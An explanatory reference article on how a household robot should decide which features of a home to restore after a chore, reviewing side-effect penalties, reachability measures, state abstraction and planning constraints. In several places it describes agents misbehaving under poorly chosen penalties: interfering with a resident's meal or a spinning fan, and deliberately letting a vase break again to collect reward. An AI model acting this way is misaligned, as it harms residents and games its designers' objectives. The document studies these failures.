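# Defining which features of a home must be restored after a robot task

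## What a robot should put back, and why the answer depends on how the home is described

Every chore a household robot does, such as tidying or folding laundry, changes the home. The resident asked for some of these changes, and most of the others are too small to notice, but a few leave the home damaged, awkward to use or dangerous. Restoration means putting back whatever ought to go back once the chore is over. To do that, the robot needs a rule for telling which changes matter. AI safety researchers have discussed this problem for about a decade under the name "side effects".

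Home robots have only just reached ordinary houses. In September 2026 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robot had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes new to it, finishing the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, does only basic chores by itself for its first buyers and has cooking blocked at the start. A robot that cooks dinner unaided is therefore a little ahead of what 1X sells, but cooking dinner is a good example because it involves heat, a door to the outside and many small objects.

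### One dinner, eight differences

Suppose a resident asks a robot for pasta with fresh basil. The robot goes out through the garden gate, picks the basil and comes back in. It takes a pan from its hook, boils the pasta on an electric hob with solid iron plates, serves it, rinses the pan and returns to its charger. After the resident has eaten, the home differs from how it was an hour earlier in countless ways, including these eight.

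| What differs | When the task began | After dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Pan | on its hook | on the draining board |
| Wooden spoon | in a jar | in the sink |
| Cutlery drawer | shut | open by a hand's width |
| Burner | at room temperature | off, with the plate still at 90 °C |
| Garden gate | shut and latched | shut, but the latch has not caught |
| Dust | lying on a shelf | partly on the floor |
| Inside of the pan | slightly worn | very slightly more worn |
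| Pasta | in the packet | eaten |

The size of a physical change is a poor guide to whether the robot should undo it. Nobody wants the pasta back, and nobody could return the dust to its old places. The pan is where a person might well have left it, and the drawer is only a nuisance. The more serious failures are the burner, which can still burn a hand, and the gate, which a toddler or a dog can now push open. Yet the gate is one of the smallest physical changes in the table. A piece of metal sits about a centimetre from where it was before, while the pan has crossed the kitchen.

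### Words for describing a home

The *raw state* of the home is its full physical description, including every position, temperature, mark and speck of dust. Nobody could write one down, but the idea is useful because any description that people or robots use is a raw state with most details left out.

A *feature* is one measurable or nameable aspect of the home, such as the temperature of the burner or the distance between the pan and its hook. A *predicate* is a feature that is either true or false, such as closed(gate), latched(gate) or on(burner).

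A *state abstraction* keeps some chosen features and ignores everything else, so it treats many different raw states as the same. Each set of raw states that it treats as the same is called a *cell*. Suppose an abstraction φ keeps only closed(gate) and on(burner), so that φ(s) is the pair of true-or-false values for a raw state s. Two such values allow four combinations, so φ sorts every possible state of the house into four cells. The gate is shut and the burner is off both before the task and after dinner, so φ gives (true, false) both times and the two states share a cell. A robot that used φ as its test would report that it had restored everything, even though the plate was at 90 °C and the latch was loose.

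Restoration also needs a *baseline*, a state to compare the home with. One option is the state when the task began. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered a penalty, d(s_i, s_0), that grows with the distance between the present state s_i and the initial state s_0. They called it very naive. A robot under this penalty would resist all change, including natural change and other people's actions, and in the pasta example it would have a reason to stop the resident eating. Their next candidate compares the home with the state it would have reached had the robot stood still, so the robot is not penalized for the resident's own actions. But standing still is hard to define, since a robot that freezes while carrying a heavy box or a pan of boiling water is not passive.

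*Reachability* is how surely and how quickly someone can get from one state to another. The open drawer is one push away from the shut drawer. The hot plate needs only time. The eaten pasta is gone for good, though a new packet would do just as well. Reachability can also differ with direction: a dog gets out through an unlatched gate in a second, and getting it back may take an afternoon, or never happen. (Relative reachability, a penalty on a robot for making states harder to reach, builds on this idea.)

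### Two ways to get it wrong

A test for restoration can raise a *false alarm* by counting a harmless difference, such as dust on the floor, as a failure to restore. It can also leave a *missed hazard* when it fails to detect a dangerous difference, such as the loose latch.

On Monday evening, the robot leaves the pan on the draining board, the burner plate cold and the gate latched. On Tuesday evening, it hangs the pan on its hook and leaves the gate closed but unlatched. Both evenings fail a test that uses the raw state, because dust moved on both. Both pass a test that uses only closed(gate) and on(burner). If the test uses latched(gate) and the temperature of the burner plate, Monday passes and Tuesday fails, as the resident would want.

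The trade-off between the two errors follows from how cells work. Suppose the home passes when every feature on the list has the same value as in the baseline. The raw states that pass then form the cell that contains the baseline. Adding a feature to the list can remove states from that cell but never add any. A longer list therefore catches every hazard the shorter list caught, and perhaps more, but it also repeats every false alarm and perhaps adds some. If the list covers the whole raw state, the cell contains only the baseline, so no hazard gets through, but no evening ever passes. An empty list produces one cell containing every state, so it never raises a false alarm but misses every hazard.

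Missing a hazard is usually worse than raising a false alarm, since a missed hazard can lead to a burn or a lost dog, while a false alarm may only waste a minute on moving a spoon. The list should still be limited, because a resident who is told every night that the home is not restored will soon stop listening and miss the warning about an open gate. A robot that acts on every false alarm also risks knocking something over each time it handles an object.

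The argument about cells covers only lists that grow by addition. Replacing one feature with another can reduce both kinds of error, so which features a list includes matters more than how many. If latched(gate) replaces the position of the pan, the list stays the same length, but a check against it no longer raises Monday's false alarm and now catches Tuesday's problem. A list with two hundred entries for cutlery and none for the gate produces both kinds of error.

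### The fan and the hiker

Amodei and colleagues noted early on that penalties based on the distance between states may be very sensitive to how the state is represented and how distance is measured. Their example was a spinning fan, which could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation. Suppose a robot is told to keep the room as it was. If its state description includes the angle of the blades, the room changes every instant, and the robot would have a reason to seize the blades and hold them at their old angle. If the description includes only on(fan), which is equally accurate, the room stays the same while the fan spins, and the robot would leave the fan alone.

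Amodei and colleagues give no method for choosing the representation when they make this remark, and in the same paper they raise an objection to lists of any kind. A robot carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for that, but a home contains many other things the robot could damage, from electrical sockets to the walls, and it may not be feasible to name them all. The robot is in effect free to wreck anything the designer leaves out. The paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that side effects are much alike across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. A household can therefore reuse most of its list from one chore to the next and improve it over time. The objection still has some force, because the reused list will lack any item nobody thought of.

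Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the point about the fan in general terms. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns from a numerical reward for its actions. According to Abel, a state abstraction determines which changes to the environment count as substantive. Abel's example is a hiker walking back to a tent on the far side of a river. Shifting clouds, a stronger breeze and a passing bird don't matter for crossing the bridge, but arriving at the river does. A map with six states is enough for this walk, though a finer description would separate standing five paces north of the bridge from standing four. Abel does not rank the two descriptions, because some problems need the extra detail and the six states work better for others.

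The features that matter for restoration are the ones that matter to the people who live in the home after the robot has finished. Abel, however, wants abstractions that let an agent learn efficiently to behave well by its own reward, so a hiker may ignore whatever doesn't affect reaching the destination, such as a bird. If a kitchen robot's reward is for dinner, then once the basil is indoors, the latch on the gate is as irrelevant to its goal as the bird is to the hiker's. An abstraction that is excellent for cooking pasta could therefore be useless for putting the house right afterwards.

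### Carts, lamps and dripping taps

Robots already leave this kind of mess, in simulation and in real flats. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a robot control system on BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of 100 simulated household tasks. Their paper, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, includes pictures from three episodes that went wrong. In one, a robot moving garden furniture tipped over a cart, which was still on its side after several attempts to right it. In another, a bedside cabinet tipped while a robot was rearranging a room, and a lamp fell into a gap between the furniture and stayed there. In the third, a robot canning food scattered cut pieces into the sink, where they stayed until the episode ended about ten minutes later.

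The paper explains this in terms of reachability, though it does not use the word. Putting such things right may require more than the robot's reach, joints or gripper allow, whereas a person could probably fish out the lamp in seconds. Whether a change is reversible therefore depends on who is there to reverse it, and a robot alone in the home until evening has fewer options than the household does.

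The benchmark's Q-score is the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot has met, while its success rate counts only the episodes in which the robot met all of them. Liang and colleagues report an average Q-score of 0.64 and complete success in 45.4% of 1,000 episodes. A lamp that falls behind a cabinet lowers these numbers only if a goal condition concerns the lamp or the fall interferes with another condition. On the food-storage task, the mean Q-score was about 0.84, yet only one run in ten was a complete success. A home that scores 0.84 on restoration might have a spoon in the wrong jar or a burner left on, and the score would not distinguish between them.

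Evidence from real homes is thinner and more anecdotal. A reporter for MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup whose humanoids are remotely controlled by human pilots. The second visit went better than the first, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). This is one customer's experience with a company that has done only a couple hundred cleanings. Still, the robot's pilot presumably knew that taps should not drip, so better machine intelligence alone may not fix the problem. A dripping tap also doesn't clearly fit either value of a predicate such as running(tap), so somebody has to decide whether it counts as running.

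### Five fields

A *restoration list* gives a target, tolerance, deadline and priority for each feature the robot must restore. The *target* is the value the feature should have at the end, and the *tolerance* is how far from the target is still acceptable. The *deadline* is when the feature must get there, and the *priority* determines what the robot does first when it cannot do everything. For the burner, the feature is the plate's temperature, and the target is room temperature, with a tolerance of a few degrees, a deadline that allows for cooling, and a high priority. The spoon might have a target of "in the kitchen", a deadline of "by tomorrow" and the lowest priority.

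The five-field form is original to this reference, but companies already use parts of it to grade robots. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that in Figure's tests, a towel had to be folded within three minutes, with its four corners within an inch of one another. That criterion gives a feature a target, a tolerance and a deadline. The tests gave no partial credit, so no feature needed a priority. The criteria in Infobae's account cover only the toys, towels and bedding involved in the chores, and any run that needed human intervention for safety counted as a failure. A restoration list also has to cover the rest of the house.

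The fields also give the order of what follows. The raw state comes first, because if it could serve as the standard, nobody would need a list. Next come writing features and targets as named conditions, finding hazards that a short list leaves out, and setting tolerances and deadlines. Which features belong on the list, and how high they rank, then depends on what people can still do in the home afterwards and what the particular household cares about. After that, the robot or someone else has to check the gate.

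## Why the full physical state cannot be the standard

No robot can restore a home's exact physical state, and requiring it to get as close as possible is a poor fallback. By that standard, a robot that breaks a cup can score better than one that disturbs some dust.

### Every action moves particles

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) looks for ways to have a powerful AI pursue its goal without changing much else. It compares a world where a signal switches the AI on with one where something blocks the signal and the AI stays off. These worlds can never be physically identical, because the signal leaves particles in different places and the effect compounds with time. A comparison of every particle therefore finds a difference whatever the AI does.

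The same holds for a kitchen robot. Its motors warm the room, its arms stir the air and its wheels leave traces of rubber on the tiles. If it went back to undo all this, it would stir the air again. One contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that even heat from a computer disturbs the atmosphere and alters later weather, and that people who wait for the computer's results do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. The contributor found it hard to see how a measure of impact could work unless it described the world much as people do when they judge what is valuable, but called this more an impression than a belief.

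Allowing a small total displacement of matter, rather than requiring exact restoration, doesn't solve the problem. A kitchen of 40 cubic metres holds nearly 50 kilograms of air, all of it moving, while a cup weighs perhaps 300 grams. If the total is weighted by mass, a draught from the door will outweigh a broken cup. Any other weighting needs a reason to count some particles more than others, and physics doesn't provide one.

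Chaotic processes can also turn a trivial action into a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. The voter changes sides, and a different candidate wins. They would still call the breakfast low impact, since many minor things could have swung such an election. In their view, only changes that someone could have predicted should count. This standard suits a household well. Nobody can foresee what follows from leaving a spoon in the sink, but an unlatched gate predictably makes it more likely that the dog will get out.

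### Sorting worlds into cells

Their remedy, which they call coarse-graining, is to describe each possible world w by the values of many chosen variables, written V_w. Worlds with the same values share a cell. The AI then estimates how probable each cell is if it is switched on and if it is not, and one possible penalty is the largest gap between the two:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

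This comparison would be useless without cells, because an exact physical world either contains the running AI or does not, so one of its two probabilities is always zero. Both probabilities can be above zero for a cell. Suppose the only variable is whether the gate is latched at bedtime, regardless of how the atoms in the latch are arranged. If the gate is latched on 98% of evenings when the robot stays off and on 90% of evenings when it works, R is 0.08.

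Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables that have little to do with a home, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think designers would need millions of such variables, if not billions, to constrain a superintelligent AI. Few people care how fast Io rotates, but the variables work as tripwires because they are so diverse that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to any values, so the aim is to catch it before it gains that control.

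Unlike Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, the features on a restoration list have to matter in themselves, or at least be warning signs of something that does. Leaving a burner on or a gate unlatched changes none of those variables, and a robot could burn down the house without affecting the Shanghai exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein can also define each variable loosely because they use so many, but a household with a list of twelve features has to be more careful about how it defines the one for the gate.

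Adding variables can make even a comparison of probabilities worse. Suppose the cup always survives when the robot is off and always breaks when it is on. With the cup as the only variable, R has its highest possible value, 1. Now add a variable for the position of some dust, with ten positions that are equally likely whether the robot is on or off. That makes twenty cells, none with a probability above 0.1, so R drops to 0.1. With a thousand positions it drops to 0.001, although the cup still breaks every time. An extra feature can therefore hide a hazard in this formula, which cannot happen in a pass-or-fail test. Adding up the gaps over all the cells instead of taking the largest would avoid the problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as only one of several options.

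### Counting what can still be reached

Another approach is to stop asking how far the home has moved from its old state and ask what has become harder to bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave this idea its best-known form. Their agent receives its reward for the task minus a penalty, which compares the present state s with a baseline state b. Both of the penalties below rest on a definition of how reachable a state y is from a state x:

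R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

This R is different from the penalty R above. Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so slower routes count for less. With γ at 0.99, if the robot can shut a drawer in one step, the state with the drawer shut has a reachability of 0.99. With γ at 1, speed doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

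The simpler penalty is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase, the robot can break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state z in the set S of all possible states, and averages the losses:

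RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ over z of max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0)

For each state z, the formula takes how reachable z was from the baseline and subtracts how reachable it is now, counting any gain as zero. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states. All four are reachable from the baseline, in which both vases are whole. After the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and raises the penalty to 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

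Krakovna and colleagues then ran an agent through three small grid games, combining three baselines with three measures. The baselines were the starting state, the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing from the start (*inaction*), and the state that would have resulted had it done nothing in place of its latest action (*stepwise inaction*). The measures were unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals.

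| Game | What happens in it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | A dish rides a belt towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal | With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the dish off the belt |
| Vase | The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks | With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and relative reachability led the agent to collect the reward and put the vase back to break |
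| Box | A box blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner for good | Unreachability failed with every baseline, while the other two measures led the agent round the longer way |

The stepwise baseline avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase games with every measure, and relative reachability and attainable utility did well with it in all three games. Krakovna has since stopped favouring this baseline, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP described a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the baseline is a house with its door open, so the robot is penalised for closing it, even if wind or burglars might come in. The robot that fetched the basil would have the same reason to leave the garden gate open.

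The box game is the closest match to the problem of using the raw state as the standard. In this game, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent can push a box down into a corner or sideways to a place from which it can push it back. Even after a sideways push, the agent can't return exactly to the start, because once it pushes the box back it is standing on the other side of it. The unreachability penalty was therefore 1 for either push, and the agent took the shortest route, as it would have with no penalty. In the sushi game, the agent behaved correctly despite the same defect. The start was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1, and the agent left the dish alone because it had no reason to touch it. Krakovna called this an artifact of the game.

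If a real home is described down to the last particle, its original state can never be restored, however the task ends. The penalty is therefore always 1, so it would not change the robot's behavior.

Relative reachability avoids that problem in the box game, but this doesn't establish that the full physical state would work as a standard in a home. The games contain only what their designers drew, such as an agent, a belt, a vase or a box, and none includes dust. They are good tests of baselines and measures, but they can't show what happens when most of the description is irrelevant detail.

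### The cup and the dust

A small calculation can illustrate the problem. Suppose a cup is either whole or broken, and some dust drifts off a shelf and into the cracks of the floor in ten stages, numbered 0 to 9. The dust can only move forward through the stages, and nobody can mend the cup. Together, the cup and the dust have 20 possible states. The baseline is (whole, 0), from which all 20 are reachable, and γ is 1.

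A careful robot takes the long way round the table to avoid the cup. Its wheels stir up the dust, and it ends at (whole, 9). From there it can reach only two states, the one it is in and (broken, 9), so it has lost 18 of the 20 states. A careless robot goes straight across, knocks over the cup and ends at (broken, 1). It can still reach the nine states in which the cup is broken and the dust is at stage 1 or later, so it has lost 11.

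| Robot | Ends at | Penalty, counting dust | Penalty, ignoring dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | (whole, 9) | 18/20 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Careless | (broken, 1) | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0.5 |

Relative reachability on the full description scores the broken cup as much the better outcome. If the description leaves out the dust, only two states remain, one with the cup whole and one with it broken. The careful robot can still reach both, while the careless one can no longer reach the state with the whole cup and so has lost half of them. The careful robot therefore ranks higher, as any resident would want.

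The example doesn't depend on an extreme amount of dust. If the careful robot leaves the cup whole and the dust at stage k, its penalty is k/10, which is higher than the careless robot's from stage 6 onwards. A finer description doesn't help either. With a thousand stages of dust, a careful robot that ends at the last stage has a penalty of 0.999, and a careless one that ends at stage 1 has a penalty of about 0.5. Unreachability can't distinguish the two robots, since neither can return to (whole, 0) and both get a penalty of 1.

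A better baseline fixes part of this. If the dust would have reached stage 9 with no robot in the room, the inaction baseline is (whole, 9). The careful robot then has a penalty of 0. A careless robot that ends at (broken, 9) has lost one state out of 20, a penalty of 0.05. The careless robot correctly gets the larger penalty, but the penalty for breaking the cup is now a tenth of what it was without the dust, and a robot in a hurry may break the cup to save time. The inaction baseline does not help when the robot's own wheels stir up the dust, because without the robot the dust would have stayed on the shelf.

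The number of states is another obstacle. The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Ten true-or-false features give 1,024 states and about a million pairs. Thirty features, barely enough to describe a cutlery drawer, give about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, but somebody again has to decide what those states should represent.

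Ignoring the dust is safe in this example because the dust doesn't affect what can happen to the cup, but other omissions are riskier. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with five states, in which an abstraction merges two states that lead to different places. What happens next then depends on how the agent reached the merged state, which the abstraction no longer records. Closed(gate) has the same fault because it merges a latched gate with an unlatched one, and the dog can push open only the unlatched one. Knowing that the gate is closed is therefore not enough to tell whether the dog can get into the street. A designer can assign weights to the merged states and average over them, but the resulting model depends on the weights chosen.

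### Putting the choice into a distance

Krakovna and colleagues were aware that a robot in a large world may never reach exactly the state it aims for. In an appendix they propose *similarity-based reachability*, which gives credit for getting close. It uses a distance δ between states:

SR(x; y) = max over π of Σ over t of (1 − γ) × γ^t × E[e^(−δ(x_t, y))]

Here x_t is the robot's state t steps after leaving x. Each step contributes e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between x_t and y. This value is 1 when the robot is in y or any other state at distance zero from y, and it shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The formula averages these values over time, giving earlier steps more weight. The paper proves that the formula reduces to ordinary reachability if δ is 0 between a state and itself and infinite between any two different states.

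A different choice of distance brings in the abstraction. Let φ be the rule that sorts raw states into cells, and set

δ(s, s′) = 0 if φ(s) = φ(s′), and ∞ otherwise.

The robot now earns 1 for each step it spends anywhere in the target's cell and 0 for every other step. If it arrives after N steps and stays, the terms from step N onwards add up to γ^N, the same value ordinary reachability gives for a state N steps away. The formula now measures reachability over the abstraction. It also avoids the problem with the gate, because the robot still starts from and moves through raw states, and only the target is a cell.

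When φ keeps the cup and ignores the dust, the careful robot's penalty is 0 again. The careless robot has lost the ten raw states, out of 20, in which the cup is whole, so its penalty is 0.5. Both penalties match those from the shorter description, although the calculation still includes the dust.

The formula rewards staying in the cell as well as reaching it. With γ at 0.9, a robot that gets the gate latched after three steps and keeps it latched scores 0.73, but if the latch springs open one step later and stays open, the score is only 0.07. That seems right, since a gate that stays latched for a moment has not been restored. However, the average still runs over raw states, so a cell with more states counts for more. If the description allowed for 90 arrangements of dust and fragments with the cup broken and only ten with it whole, the penalty for breaking the cup would be 10/100, or 0.1.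 Averaging over cells instead avoids this problem. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

The distance δ can take values between zero and infinity, so it can give a chipped cup partial credit, much as a tolerance does. But whoever sets δ has to decide that dust counts for nothing and a latch counts for a great deal, because the formula works equally well with a distance that tracks dust and ignores the latch. Leike and colleagues thought Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal was likely to depend on such choices too.

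### Can a measure ignore how the home is described?

Some researchers have hoped to avoid choosing features. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility, once listed properties that a good measure of impact should have. One was independence from representation, meaning that two robots that describe the world differently but do the same things, with the same effects, should calculate roughly the same impact. Turner no longer endorses the list as a way of grading measures, but the property is appealing because it would let a measure run on any description of the home, so nobody would have to pick features.

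No useful measure can give the same scores under every possible list of features used to describe a home. An empty list treats all physical states as the same, so any measure computed from it must give a broken cup and a whole one the same score. A measure that had to give the same scores under every list would therefore never distinguish the two cups.

A fairer version of the wish is for agreement only among descriptions that keep every difference the household cares about. Suppose the household cares only whether the cup is whole. Descriptions with and without dust then both qualify. Unreachability still gives the careful robot a penalty of 1 with dust and 0 without it, and relative reachability gives 0.9 and 0. Adding dust to the description reduced Armstrong and Levinstein's largest gap between cells from 1 to 0.1. Relative reachability depends on the description even when there is no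 dust in the room. If a description distinguishes nine patterns in which the cup can break, it has ten states, and a cup broken in one pattern can never reach the other nine. The penalty for breaking the cup is then 0.9, compared with 0.5 if the description distinguishes only whole from broken.

A reachability measure can pass this fairer test by using sets of states instead of single states, an option Krakovna mentioned on AXRP. For example, the two sets could be "cup whole" and "cup broken", with a set counted as reachable if any state in it is. The penalty for breaking the cup is then 0.5 with or without dust, and whether there are nine break patterns or nine hundred. But the penalty is stable only because someone has already defined the two sets, which means choosing the features. With attainable utility, someone makes the same decision by choosing which goals to count.

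In the same interview, Krakovna doubted that a measure of impact could be both useful and free of human values, and cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the spill matters if the water was special in some way, and we cannot determine which it was from any amount of physical detail about the splash.

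Krakovna's rule of thumb was to use the coarsest description that still captures the differences people value. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the description should record colour, but it can leave out the positions of the molecules. Krakovna hoped that a household robot might learn suitable features by itself as it learned to do chores, but had not tried to build such a robot. The hiker's problem applies here, because a robot trained to cook will learn the features that matter for cooking.

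A standard based on the robot's senses would ignore the arrangement of air molecules if the robot can't perceive them, but it could also ignore hazards. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* saw some promise in this approach but pointed out that people can't easily perceive poisonous gas in a room either. A description limited to what a person would notice would leave out dust and air currents, but it could also leave out a gas leak.

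## Writing the restoration list as named conditions

Someone who has decided that the burner matters and the dust doesn't still has to tell the robot what it may do to the burner. "The burner should be off" could mean that the robot must never switch it on, that it should try to switch it off afterwards, or that it must switch it off afterwards. Planning researchers wrote down the first two rules more than thirty years ago, but the burner needs the third.

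### Two constraints from 1994

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wanted to make Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm people precise enough for ordinary planning software to use. Such software represents a state as a set of named facts, and each action makes some facts true and others false. A plan with n actions passes through states W_0 through W_n, where W_0 is the state when the user gives the command.

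The constraint *dont-disturb(C)* forbids the robot to make the condition C false at any point:

if C holds in W_0, then C holds in W_j for every j from 1 to n.

The constraint *restore(C)* applies only to the last state, and it gives way to the goal G:

if C holds in W_0, then either C holds in W_n or G requires C to be false.

Their examples of dont-disturb include never deleting a file that has no backup on tape. Their examples of restore include hanging up phones, closing drawers and putting utensils back.

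Because both rules begin with "if C holds in W_0", the robot doesn't have to clean up after anyone else. A drawer that was already open may stay open. For the same reason, these constraints can't contradict one another. A household could ask for both restore(closed(drawer)) and restore(open(drawer)), and the robot would leave the drawer as it found it.

The order of priority is dont-disturb, then the goal, then restore. A robot refuses an order it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but accepts one that will leave a mess.

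Weld and Etzioni's planner first looks for a plan that reaches the goal without breaking any dont-disturb constraint, and ignores the restore constraints. In a second phase, it checks each effect of the plan's actions against the restore constraints. Wherever an effect breaks one, the planner adds a cleanup goal, such as closing the drawer again. It checks the cleanup actions too, since wiping crumbs off a counter can dirty the floor. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and goes on to the next.

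This can leave a mess that the robot could have avoided. Suppose the robot can open a pasta packet by tearing it or by cutting it neatly, and only a neatly cut packet will close again. Nothing in the first phase favors cutting, so the robot may tear the packet, which it can't mend in the second phase. Weld and Etzioni knew of the problem but said it hadn't come up in the cases they had examined, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to undo.

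Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, avoid it by counting the mess while the planner is still choosing. Their measure of disruption is the number of facts that differ between the first state and the last. In one example, a truck has to deliver two packages, and two plans are equally short. One leaves the truck away from its starting place and has a disruption of 6, while the other brings it back and has a disruption of 4. (Each thing that ends up somewhere new counts twice, because one fact about its location becomes false and another becomes true.)

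Counting exactly how many facts a plan leaves changed takes a lot of computation. Pozanco and colleagues' planner solved 948 of 1,847 standard planning problems when it ignored disruption, but at most 138 when it compared the first and last states exactly. A less demanding method, which adds a penalty to each action that changes an original fact, solved up to 893. That method can discourage a robot from making a mess but doesn't encourage it to clean one up, because the penalty remains even if the robot later reverses the change. Once the robot has opened a drawer, shutting it only adds another action to the plan's total, so the plan with the lowest total leaves the drawer open. Both methods also treat every fact alike, so an open drawer counts as much as a lit burner. Pozanco and colleagues leave it to future work to let users say which facts matter more.

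### Why the hob needs a third rule

Suppose the household chooses dont-disturb(off(burner)). When an action threatens a dont-disturb constraint, Weld and Etzioni's planner has four options:

- accept the action, if its effect was already true at the start
- prevent the effect, if it happens only under certain conditions
- satisfy the constraint in another way, if it allows for alternatives
- reject the action.

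If the burner was off at the start, the planner can only take the last option and reject the action. Switching on a burner always turns it on, and the constraint has no alternatives. The robot therefore can't cook the pasta, though it could if someone had already left the burner on.

With restore(off(burner)), the robot can cook, and it will normally switch the burner off in the second phase. But if the planner finds no way to do that, perhaps because the gripper can turn the knob in only one direction, the planner drops the cleanup goal and the robot cooks dinner anyway. The planner would also drop the goal of restoring a spoon that the robot couldn't reach. An order to keep the soup warm cancels the constraint because the goal then requires the burner to be on, so the robot could return to its charger and leave the soup on the heat.

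The hob needs a rule that lets the burner be on during the task but requires it to be off at the end, whatever the goal. Such a rule could be called *must-end(C)*:

C holds in W_n.

This drops the condition about W_0 and the exception for the goal. A designer can add it to an ordinary planner by attaching C to every goal, so that "cook pasta" becomes "cook pasta and have the burner off". The order of priority is then dont-disturb, must-end, the goal, and then restore. A robot that can't turn the knob back will not light the burner. A robot that has to keep soup warm must either stay until it can switch the burner off or decline the job.

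W_n also has to mean the state in which the robot stops, even if the dinner task has failed. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) similarly argues that household robots in general should keep to their safety requirements even when they can't complete a task, and that their obligations should carry over from one task to the next until the surroundings are safe.

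Dont-disturb can come close to this rule if the condition includes an alternative. Under dont-disturb(off(burner) or attended(burner)), the robot may light the burner while it stands there but must switch it off before leaving. The starting state is again a weakness, because if the burner was on and unattended when the command came, the condition was already false and the robot may leave the burner on.

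Must-end has a drawback too, because these rules can conflict with the goal and with one another. Pozanco and colleagues note that it is often impossible to tell in advance which original facts a planner can preserve without making the task unsolvable. If a household put every feature under must-end, its robot might refuse most chores. Must-end makes sense for a few hazards, such as the burner and the gate, while restore is enough for the spoon.

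### Three values to aim for

The robot also needs a target value for each feature. This could be the value at the start, the value the feature would have had if the robot had done nothing, or a fixed value that counts as safe or tidy. Weld and Etzioni assume that only the robot changes the world, so in their setting the first two are always the same, but they can differ in a house with people in it.

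| Situation | Value at the start | Value had the robot done nothing | Fixed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burner is off and the robot cooks on it | off | off | off |
| The burner is already on, under a resident's stock | on | on, until the resident turns it off | off |
| A resident shuts the window during the task because of rain | open | shut | shut, if the household chose that |
| A resident moves a chair to the balcony during the task | at the table | on the balcony | at the table |

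Restoring a feature to its value at the start of the task works well for features that have no generally correct setting, such as the angle of an armchair or the page at which a cookbook lies open. The robot only has to record that value before it begins. Restoring the starting value causes problems if somebody else changes the feature during the task. The robot would then reopen a window that someone had closed against the rain, or take a chair away from the person who had just moved it.

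If residents or the weather may change a feature in the meantime, the right target is the value it would have had if the robot had done nothing. Nobody can observe that value, but a robot can approximate it by logging its own changes and undoing only those that nobody has since altered. It would then leave the window and the chair alone. As with the vase on the belt, this target is wrong when the robot has prevented some harm, such as a pot boiling over.

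A fixed value is right for hazards and for objects with an agreed place. It would also turn off a burner that somebody left on by accident, which the other two targets would leave burning. But it would ruin the stock by turning off the burner under it, so the robot should ask before it switches off a burner that it didn't light. If nobody answers, the robot should switch it off, because spoiling the stock is a less serious mistake than allowing a fire.

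### An abandoned onion

*Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (Has, Groza and Pomarlan, 2024) describes a system built around fixed values. When a user cancels a command halfway through, the system takes over and plans how to leave the kitchen clean and stable. It uses PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and runs in a kitchen simulator.

The system relies on *derived predicates*, which the planner works out from other facts. Under one of them, a perishable food is safe if it is in the fridge, either directly or inside a container such as a bowl. Vessels and utensils have similar rules. After any cancelled command, the goal is always for every object in the kitchen to be safe. The robot can close things, move them, put them down and turn devices off. It has no action for turning a device on, so it could not relight a burner.

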